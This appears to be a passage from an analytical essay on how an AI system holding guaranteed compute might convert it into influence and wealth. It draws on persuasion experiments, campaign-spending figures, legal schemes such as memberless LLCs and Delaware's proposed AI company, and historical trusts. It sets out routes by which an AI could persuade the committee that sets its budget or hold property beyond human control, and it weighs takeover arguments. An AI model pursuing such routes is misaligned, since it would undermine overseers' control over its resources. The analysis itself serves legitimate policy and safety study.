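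Experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland had similar results. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The persuasive effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, perhaps because voters had weaker opinions about it than about Trump. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but this doesn't seem to have deterred them.

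*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people, in which models asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that changed the most opinions didn't collect the most signatures. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, arguing from facts about the issue was one of the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Most of the additional signatures came from people who already agreed with the cause. A holder might therefore get more action by looking for sympathizers than by arguing with opponents.

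### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people across 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. The AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Coaching the debaters on the AI's methods narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

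The AI's main advantage was the speed and length of its replies. It replied in less than a second with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. A holder needs little surplus compute for this, since six replies of 294 words come to roughly 2,300 tokens, which would cost about 9 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's price.

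In the last experiment, each person could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The AI's increase was probably more than the cost of its inference, so in principle a system could raise money for its own compute this way. But the researchers had just given the donors this money, and had also paid them to have the conversation.

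Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A holder that wanted lasting support would have to keep talking to people, or time its conversations for just before a decision.

### What it costs to persuade one person

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what chatbot persuasion would cost a campaign. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos or real campaign ads. In the first experiment, support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still up about 5 points roughly a month later. On that basis, 100 conversations produce about five lasting supporters, and

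cost per persuaded person = cost of one conversation / 0.05

The researchers recruited people in three ways to find the cost of a conversation. They bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot, bought similar ads that offered $1 for doing so, and priced conversations on Prolific, a site where people take surveys for pay.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded person |
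| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta ad, unpaid conversation | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube ad, no conversation | $0.05 | $100 |

Advertising for the unpaid conversations cost $199.74 and brought in 55 people, at $3.63 each, and inference added about 5 cents per person. Free compute would therefore lower the cost of persuading someone from $74 to $73.

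In the eight-GPU grant example, the surplus compute rents for $168,000 a year. At $74 per person, that would be enough to persuade about 2,300 people. If listeners cost nothing and inference were the only expense, the same money would pay for 3.4 million conversations, which would persuade 168,000 people.

Because attention is expensive, it can make sense to spend more compute on each listener. Writing 12 replies per turn would raise the cost of inference from 5 cents to about 60 cents, and the cost of the whole conversation from $3.68 to $4.23. This 15% increase would be worthwhile if persuasion rose by more than 15%. For the small Llama model, persuasion rose by half. For the commercial models, writing 20 replies would cost about 26% more and increase persuasion by only about 8%. A holder that couldn't lease out its surplus compute might as well use it for the extra replies anyway.

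The comparison with YouTube is much less certain than it looks in the table. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey, where people had to watch it, would remain if it ran as a real ad. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, and assumed that chatbots would lose none of their effect outside surveys. With the median answer, 14%, the cost of ads would fall to about $7 per persuaded person, far below that of chatbots, unless chatbots worked much better in practice than in the surveys.

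Chatbots are also harder to use on a large scale. About 8,250 people saw the Meta ad that offered $1, and only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. Prolific has around 110,000 active US users, enough for 5,500 votes. After reaching both groups, the holder would gain nothing from more compute or money without another way to reach people.

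### Persuasion in everyday conversations

A chatbot that people already use wouldn't have to buy their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether such a chatbot could persuade its users by building one and recruiting 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

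The stealth arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Support for a basic income of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the stealth arguments and 21 with the open conversation, and the 1-point shift could easily have been due to chance.

The main problem was that conversations offered the chatbot few openings to bring up basic income. The researchers had chosen the topic partly because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had encountered a mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics, which raised the share to 60%. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. People whose conversations offered more openings heard more of the arguments but weren't more persuaded, perhaps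 because a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion.

About 1,150 people in the stealth group finished the study, so a shift of 1 percentage point is about 12 people. The group had 92,308 conversations, roughly 8,000 for each additional supporter. At 5 cents per conversation, the inference would cost $400 per supporter, several times as much as recruiting listeners through Meta. A company with a popular chatbot would be running those conversations anyway, while a grant holder would first have to attract the users.

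A weak model is probably not the explanation. One of the two models was Claude Sonnet 5, and Velez and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet models tended to be more persuasive than their competitors in earlier research, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). A more forceful chatbot might have changed more minds, but users rated even this restrained one as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that chatbots persuade less when people think they are politically biased, so a system that pushed too hard could lose users and have less effect on those who stayed.

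### What money buys in politics

A holder with money can pay others to reach people. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. People chose to spend this money, so the figure is useful only as a scale for comparison. Matching it would take the yearly surplus of about 1,100 grants like the one in the example.

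The $187 million covers showing the ads, not making them. In early October, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) had reported average spending of about $470,000 per ad. AI may make an ad much cheaper to produce, but a campaign still has to pay for airtime. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI.

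At $100 per person persuaded, which is Chen and colleagues' estimate for ordinary ads, $187 million would persuade 1.9 million people. At the $7 implied by the median expert, it would persuade 26 million, which is hard to believe and shows how rough these figures are. Competing ads also partly cancel each other out, and a new spender would have many competitors. Campaigns and their allies had spent more than the annual budgets of a handful of states by late October, according to PBS News' *Campaigns spend big to sway voters with increasingly personal attack ads* (2026).

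Political scientists mostly find that campaign spending has small effects on how people vote. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 49 field experiments that found campaign contact had minimal effects in general elections. A holder's money would probably have more effect on an obscure question, such as a local rule about electricity for data centers, where few voters have a firm opinion and nobody else is advertising.

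Donations can buy access to politicians even if they don't buy many votes. In a field experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The group told a randomly chosen subset of the offices that these members were donors. Those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the other offices. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

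The evidence on lobbying is more mixed. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz estimated in 2009 that companies that lobbied for a one-time US tax break on foreign profits saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent. Because that lobbying succeeded, the figure is weak evidence of the average return. Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues for their 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change* and found that most efforts to change policy failed and that money was only weakly linked to success. This is partly because well-funded groups often oppose each other, and blocking a change is easier than making one. The advantage of blocking would help an AI system defend a compute guarantee it already had, but would make it harder to get a larger one through the legislature.

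An AI system could also hire people to help it get an audience. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of the US and UK, reports that the public penalizes campaigns for using AI to contact people, as well as for trying to persuade them. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were equally persuasive whether they identified themselves as AI or claimed to be human, which suggests that people object more to being contacted by AI than to its arguments. If the law allowed the system to pay a human organizer, that person could set up meetings and leave much of the writing to the AI.

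### From changing opinions to holding power

Changing people's answers on an opinion survey gives an AI system power only if they act on their new opinions when it matters. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Simon accepts that AI systems can persuade people but thinks it may be harder to turn that ability into real influence. The field experiment supports this view. Hackenburg and colleagues add that there may be psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded, however capable the model.

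Linch (2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that AI persuasion is within the human range today but may soon go well beyond it, and that it could be a key ability in many of the earliest ways AI might take over. A much more persuasive system might also overcome the shortage of attention by being so useful or enjoyable to talk to that people seek it out. The existing experiments can't rule this out because they tested current models, mostly in single conversations.

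Even without better models, cheap persuasion could change who has influence. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it could help the richest campaigns, which can pay for the best systems and the widest reach, or help small charities compete with them. If everyone has access to the same models, the companies that supply them may gain power by deciding which positions those models will argue for. A grant holder that relied on another company's model would be subject to those decisions like any other customer, so it could have plenty of compute and still be unable to use the model to argue for its own position.

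The doubters' case is strongest for mass persuasion, because a small effect has to reach very many people to matter. But many decisions depend on only a few people, some of whom have to listen as part of their job. Suppose a committee decides each year whether to renew the example grant, which is worth $192,000 at rental prices, and asks the system for a report. If a better argument raised the chance of renewal by 5 percentage points, it would be worth $9,600 to the system and might cost a few dollars of compute. Nobody has tested how well AI persuades such a committee. Its members would know that the system had a stake in the outcome, and they could ask someone else to check its claims. Still, a system that wanted more compute would have more reason to persuade the people who set its budget than to persuade the public.

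## What law and history show about owners that are not mortal people

The conversion argument depends on *k*, the fraction of its earnings that an AI system keeps, because the system can't reinvest money that somebody else is entitled to take. Companies, churches, universities and trusts don't die as people do, and they have held wealth for centuries. AI systems don't yet have the legal standing of these institutions, and few of the institutions that have it have compounded their wealth undisturbed for long.

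### AI systems and property under present law

In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and duties, including a company. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017), by the law professor Shawn Bayern, starts from the accepted view that autonomous software is not a legal person. An AI system therefore can't own a chip, sign a lease or sue a client who doesn't pay. It also can't open a bank account in its own name, because banks must identify their customers. It could hold the key to a cryptocurrency wallet without using a bank, but it wouldn't legally own the money and couldn't sue if somebody took it.

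*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve US states since 2022 that would deny AI systems personhood, declare them non-conscious or do something related. Four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) dates the first three to 2022, 2023 and 2024. Tennessee's bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2 in April 2026, according to *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (AI Law Wiki, 2026). *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) still counted "at least four" states with bans in November.

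More states may ban AI personhood. Oklahoma's House approved a ban by 94 to 2 in March, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) shows it still advancing in April. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator announced another in September. The Regulatory Review criticizes these measures because none has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing new science, and reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court.

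Accountability is one of the main motives for proposals to deny AI personhood. The sponsor of Ohio's proposal wants to stop people from blaming their AI for what they did with it (Ohio Capital Journal, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). The sponsor of Oklahoma's proposal told a reporter that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood*).

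The laws in Idaho, Utah and Tennessee don't clearly prevent a company from owning property while an AI makes all its decisions, which matters to a holder of guaranteed compute. Idaho and Utah bar government bodies from recognizing an AI as a legal person. Tennessee excludes AI from the definitions of "human being," "life" and "natural person," but a company isn't a natural person either, and it can still own property. Ohio's bill comes closer to preventing this arrangement, since it would deny AI systems legal rights as managers and property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*.

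### Companies with no human members

Bayern has argued for more than a decade that software can already get most of the benefits of personhood by controlling a company. He favors the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of business whose owners, called members, usually aren't liable for its debts. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets most of its internal rules. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he suggested that an LLC with no members would suit software that handles its own money.

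Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a specified piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software's hardware and any intellectual property to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC without members.

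If this worked for the grant of eight GPUs in the running example, the LLC would own the rent from the seven surplus chips, and no member could withdraw it. Apart from taxes, *k* would be close to 1. The software would need a lawyer on retainer or the ability to hire one, because a company that doesn't answer a lawsuit loses by default.

Matt Scherer, the main critic of this reading, argues that an LLC without members stops being an LLC. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons." Bayern replies that this definition does not apply where the context requires otherwise, and that another part of the same statute allows an LLC to continue for a time without members. He adds that Virginia's statute sets no default deadline for replacing the last member. More broadly, Scherer argues that legislators never intended anything like this and that judges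 would refuse to allow it. Bayern answers that one-owner companies are now routine, though critics once saw them as an abuse too.

Bayern also describes versions in which an LLC keeps its members but they have no power. In one, the founder sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both, so that each is the other's only member. In another, an LLC has 1,000 members scattered around the country, and any change to its rules needs the agreement of 990. The founder pays 20 of them to promise always to vote no, so at most 980 can agree. Four friends of the project could do much the same by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere. In a shorter piece for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether this really differs from having no members at all.

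Keeping one friendly founder as the only member is simpler but much weaker. Bayern points out that the founder could normally rewrite the agreement at any time and take the money. Having a sympathetic human hold an AI system's earnings has the same weakness.

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) agrees that the method works and considers it dangerous. The software could use the company's rights to own property, make contracts, speak and spend money on political campaigns. It could also form more companies and put other programs in charge of them, so one grant of legal standing could lead to any number of software-run companies. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, because software has no body to imprison and doesn't fear death.

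He also doubts that governments could stop them. A company can move to another state or country, most American states don't know who controls the companies they register, and states compete for registration fees. Bayern agrees that a single permissive state is enough, because other states apply the home state's law to a company's internal affairs. Corporations are somewhat less open to software than LLCs, because a corporation's managers must be natural persons, while other kinds of firm may have a company as manager (Rhee 2024, *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*).

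No reported court decision seems to have addressed a memberless company run by software. Bayern's reading of the statutes is careful, but a holder with a fortune at stake would be relying on the first judge to hear such a case to agree with it. A company whose members have no power looks safer, since judges routinely enforce the voting rules this requires. Even then, as Bayern concedes, a legislature could change the statute.

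### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware may soon allow companies run by AI. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in the state. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, in which an AI agent runs the business without routine human supervision. The company could own property, sue and be sued, and pursue any lawful purpose except banking. A committee would choose the participants for a 30-month trial. The bill was still a draft in late November, and a legislator told Spotlight Delaware that the assembly would not consider it until the following year.

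The draft gives the AI control of the business but no ownership. Every AIC must have exactly one member, a human or a Delaware business. The member can dissolve the company at will, alter the AI's training and abilities, and keep whatever is left after debts are paid. Only the member can sue in the company's name. The AI may decide to pay profits to the member but has no claim on them. In the conversion formula, *k* is whatever the member allows.

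Several of these rules would block Bayern's methods. An AIC with no member has to dissolve, and one AIC can't be a member of another, so two AICs can't own each other. But the definition of a member includes any Delaware LLC, so someone might try to make a memberless LLC the member of an AIC, if the committee didn't notice.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for the bill in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project's industry side, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that a legal identity makes an AI agent's conduct traceable and gives injured people someone to sue. If the United States doesn't provide one, they expect the business to move offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach.

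The objections so far are mostly about liability. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that House Oversight Committee chairman James Comer demanded documents in October and raised the possibility of a federal law. A Berkeley law professor called the protection for owners too generous. TechSpot also reports that company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez has mentioned the fees AICs could generate. That fits LoPucki's account of why states are poor regulators of companies.

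### Would property rights make AI systems safer?

Salib and Goldstein's case for letting AI systems own property and make contracts starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other side does, although both would be better off at peace. With invented numbers, the payoffs to either side might be:

| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
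| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Attacking is always worth one point more, so both sides attack and get 1 each. If the two sides can trade, and trade adds 2 to each side's payoff from peace, then peace is worth 5 and a surprise attack only 4. Neither side then gains by breaking a peace that it expects the other to keep, though a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise to treat AI systems kindly doesn't have the same effect, because humans would gain nothing by keeping it and the AI systems would have little reason to believe it.

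Barnett, who expects AI to push human wages down, also favors giving AI systems these rights. He argues that they would then gain more from trade than from conflict, and that output would be higher. An AI system that keeps part of its pay has a reason to find the work it does best and to do it well. The size of the gain depends on whether pay affects how the system works, and today's models already work without it.

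Critics reply that the same rights give AI systems the means to overpower humans. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* mentions both arguments without choosing between them. Hoel and Aguirre side with the critics, arguing that almost any right for AI, including control of a machine-only company, starts a slide toward a "rights monster" that leaves humans without power. They would require AI systems to be controlled by natural persons, to be registered, and to have decisions that are readable in court.

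The critics' best point is that the payoffs may change over time. If trade makes an AI system rich enough to raise its payoff for a surprise attack from 4 to 6, attacking is again a better option than peace. The gains from trade could also shrink, since an AI system that could make nearly everything for itself might get very little from dealing with people.

The best counterargument is that wealth also gives an AI system something to lose. Money in a bank that a court can freeze reduces what the system would gain by attacking, because it would forfeit the money. A data center with its own power supply increases that gain, because the system could keep using it during a conflict. The effect of wealth therefore depends largely on what AI systems are allowed to own. Assadi suggests that humans keep owning the land and the companies that supply compute, which would keep most of an AI system's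 wealth in forms it would lose by attacking. A compute guarantee also discourages attack as long as humans can still switch it off.

Refusing rights doesn't remove the danger either, because an AI system that can't own anything has nothing to forfeit. The peace argument seems fairly strong while AI systems depend on human courts and suppliers, but weak once they no longer do. Neither side has tested it on real AI systems that own property, and a trial like Delaware's wouldn't test it, since its agents own nothing.

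### Franklin's loan funds

Medieval monasteries were among the first owners in Europe that outlived their members. Hoel and Aguirre trace the idea of a fictional legal person to a pope's comments on monasteries in about 1250. English lords soon complained that land given to the Church never came back to them, and that the Church had no heirs to pay the dues owed at a death. Edward I restricted such gifts in 1279, and Henry VIII closed the monasteries and took their land in the 1530s. Since then, a few donors have more deliberately tested how far money can grow if nobody spends it.

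Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each for funds that were to run for 200 years. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to young married tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship, then lend out the repayments. Franklin calculated in his will that each fund would hold £131,000 after 100 years, and the city would then spend £100,000 of it on public works. The other £31,000 would grow to £4,061,000 over the next century, and the city and its state would share that sum.

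At the exchange rate of Franklin's time, that final sum was about $18 million. Boston's fund held almost $5 million in 1990, and Philadelphia's held a little over $2 million.

The first problem was finding borrowers, because fewer young men served apprenticeships as factories replaced workshops. Some who did borrow failed to repay, and money the managers couldn't lend earned little. Boston did better by placing much of its fund with an insurance company that invested it, while Philadelphia kept making loans and collected them badly. Franklin's descendants also sued unsuccessfully for the Philadelphia money in the 1890s.

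Over such a long period, small shortfalls in annual return greatly reduce the final sum. Money grows about 17,300-fold in 200 years at 5% a year, but only about 2,550-fold at 4%. A manager who charged one percentage point a year would therefore reduce the fund's final value by 85%. Franklin's planned spending after the first century cut the final sum by about three quarters.

Even perfect management wouldn't have increased the funds' share of the economy. American output, before adjusting for inflation, grew about 30,000-fold, from a little under $200 million in 1790 to about $6 trillion in 1990. A fund that earned Franklin's 5% every year and spent nothing would have ended with little more than half its original share. In the share equation, *s* was 1 and *r* was 5%, but *g* was about 5.3%.

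### The Thellusson will

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, alarmed people much more. When he died in 1797, he left most of his fortune, about £600,000 plus some land, to trustees who had to reinvest all the income until every descendant alive at his death had died. They would then divide the fortune among a few male heirs. One estimate was that the fortune would grow to more than £14 million, which required growth of about 5.5% a year.

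The family sued to overturn the will and lost its final appeal in the House of Lords in 1805. Parliament had already passed the Accumulations Act of 1800, which generally limited such reinvestment to the giver's lifetime or 21 years after death, with some allowance for heirs who were still children. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's will, so the trust ran until 1856, when the last of those descendants died. The heirs then fought over who should inherit until the House of Lords settled the dispute in 1859. By the usual account, legal costs and poor management had used up so much that the heirs received little more than Thellusson had left.

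When Parliament acted in 1800, the trust was three years old and had hardly grown, but legislators were convinced by forecasts of its growth that one family might become too powerful. They banned the method for everybody and left Thellusson's own trust to the courts and lawyers.

A similar limit would severely restrict an AI holder. The holder in the earlier example, which gained 5% a year on the rest of the economy, needed 184 years to reach a 1% share. In 21 years its share would not quite triple. However, a 2009 law in England removed the limit for most private trusts and kept a 21-year limit for charities.

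### University endowments

Endowments are the best evidence that a permanent owner can also do very well. An endowment is a fund that a university invests and keeps, spending only part of the return. Thomas Piketty, whose forecasts Trammell and Patel discuss, compared American endowments by size in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. These are average returns for 1980 to 2010, after inflation and management costs:

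| Endowment | Average return per year |
| --- | --- |
| Harvard, Yale and Princeton | 10.2% |
| Others above $1 billion | 8.8% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 7.8% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 7.1% |
| Below $100 million | 6.2% |

Piketty's explanation is that large endowments can afford better management and harder-to-find investments. Harvard was spending about $100 million a year to manage an endowment of some $30 billion, or 0.3%. A university with a $1 billion endowment would spend 10% of it every year on the same team.

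Universities typically spend about 5% of their endowments each year. At that spending rate, the top three endowments grew at 5.2% a year before new gifts, while the American economy grew at a little under 3%, so their size relative to the economy would have doubled in roughly 30 years. The smallest group grew at 1.2% and would have lost more than a third of its relative size over the same period. Both groups spent at about the same rate, so the difference came from their returns.

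Larger endowments haven't always earned higher returns. In the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years, smaller endowments did better than the largest ones because they held more ordinary stocks, which rose strongly. Taxes can also reduce returns. In 2017 Congress passed a 1.4% tax on the investment income of the richest private universities, and in 2025 it raised the top rate to 8%. An 8% tax on the whole of a 10% return would take 0.8 percentage points a year. At their historical returns, the largest endowments would still grow faster than the economy, but Congress could raise the rate again.

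Judging by the endowments, *r* may matter as much as *s* for a new holder of a compute grant. The surplus in the running example is worth $168,000 a year, so even after decades of saving, the holder would be in the bottom row of the table.

### How an AI holder would differ from a trust

Trusts and endowments rely on people to choose investments, collect debts and argue in court. Those people charge fees, make mistakes and sometimes neglect a fund whose founder died a century ago. An AI holder could do much of this work on its own compute. If it cares about anything, it would also care about the result. The officials in Philadelphia, by contrast, had little reason to chase late payments on Franklin's loans.

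An AI holder could also change its plans, for example by moving into another line of business if its own was disappearing. Franklin's rule about apprentices made sense in 1789 but much less once factories had taken over, and by then Franklin was dead and couldn't revise it. Expert advice should also be cheaper for an AI holder, which would remove one reason small endowments earn less. It would still lack the contacts that get Harvard into private investments.

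An even bigger difference is that Franklin made one deposit, whereas a compute grant provides new income every year. If he had arranged for each fund to receive another £1,000 annually, at the same 5% return it would have held about £2.6 million after a century instead of £131,000. An AI holder that also earned wages would build capital even faster, although those wages may be little more than the rent on its chips.

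In other respects, the AI holder is worse off than the funds. Franklin's cities and Harvard had an undisputed right to own property and defend it in court, and the Thellusson trustees won when the family challenged them. An AI holder today would need a company or a friendly human to own things for it, and either arrangement could fail at the first lawsuit. An AI holder can also become outdated in months. Harvard hires new managers, but if an AI system had to run a better successor to stay competitive, the successor might not carry on with its plans.

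Lawmakers are likely to watch AI systems that own assets at least as closely as they watched Thellusson's trust. Four states barred AI personhood before any AI system could legally own anything, much as Parliament acted while the trust was still small. Competition between states may weaken such limits. In 1983, South Dakota abolished its limit on how long a trust can last, and several other states followed to attract trust business. If AI-run companies pay a lot in fees, some state will probably want to attract them too.
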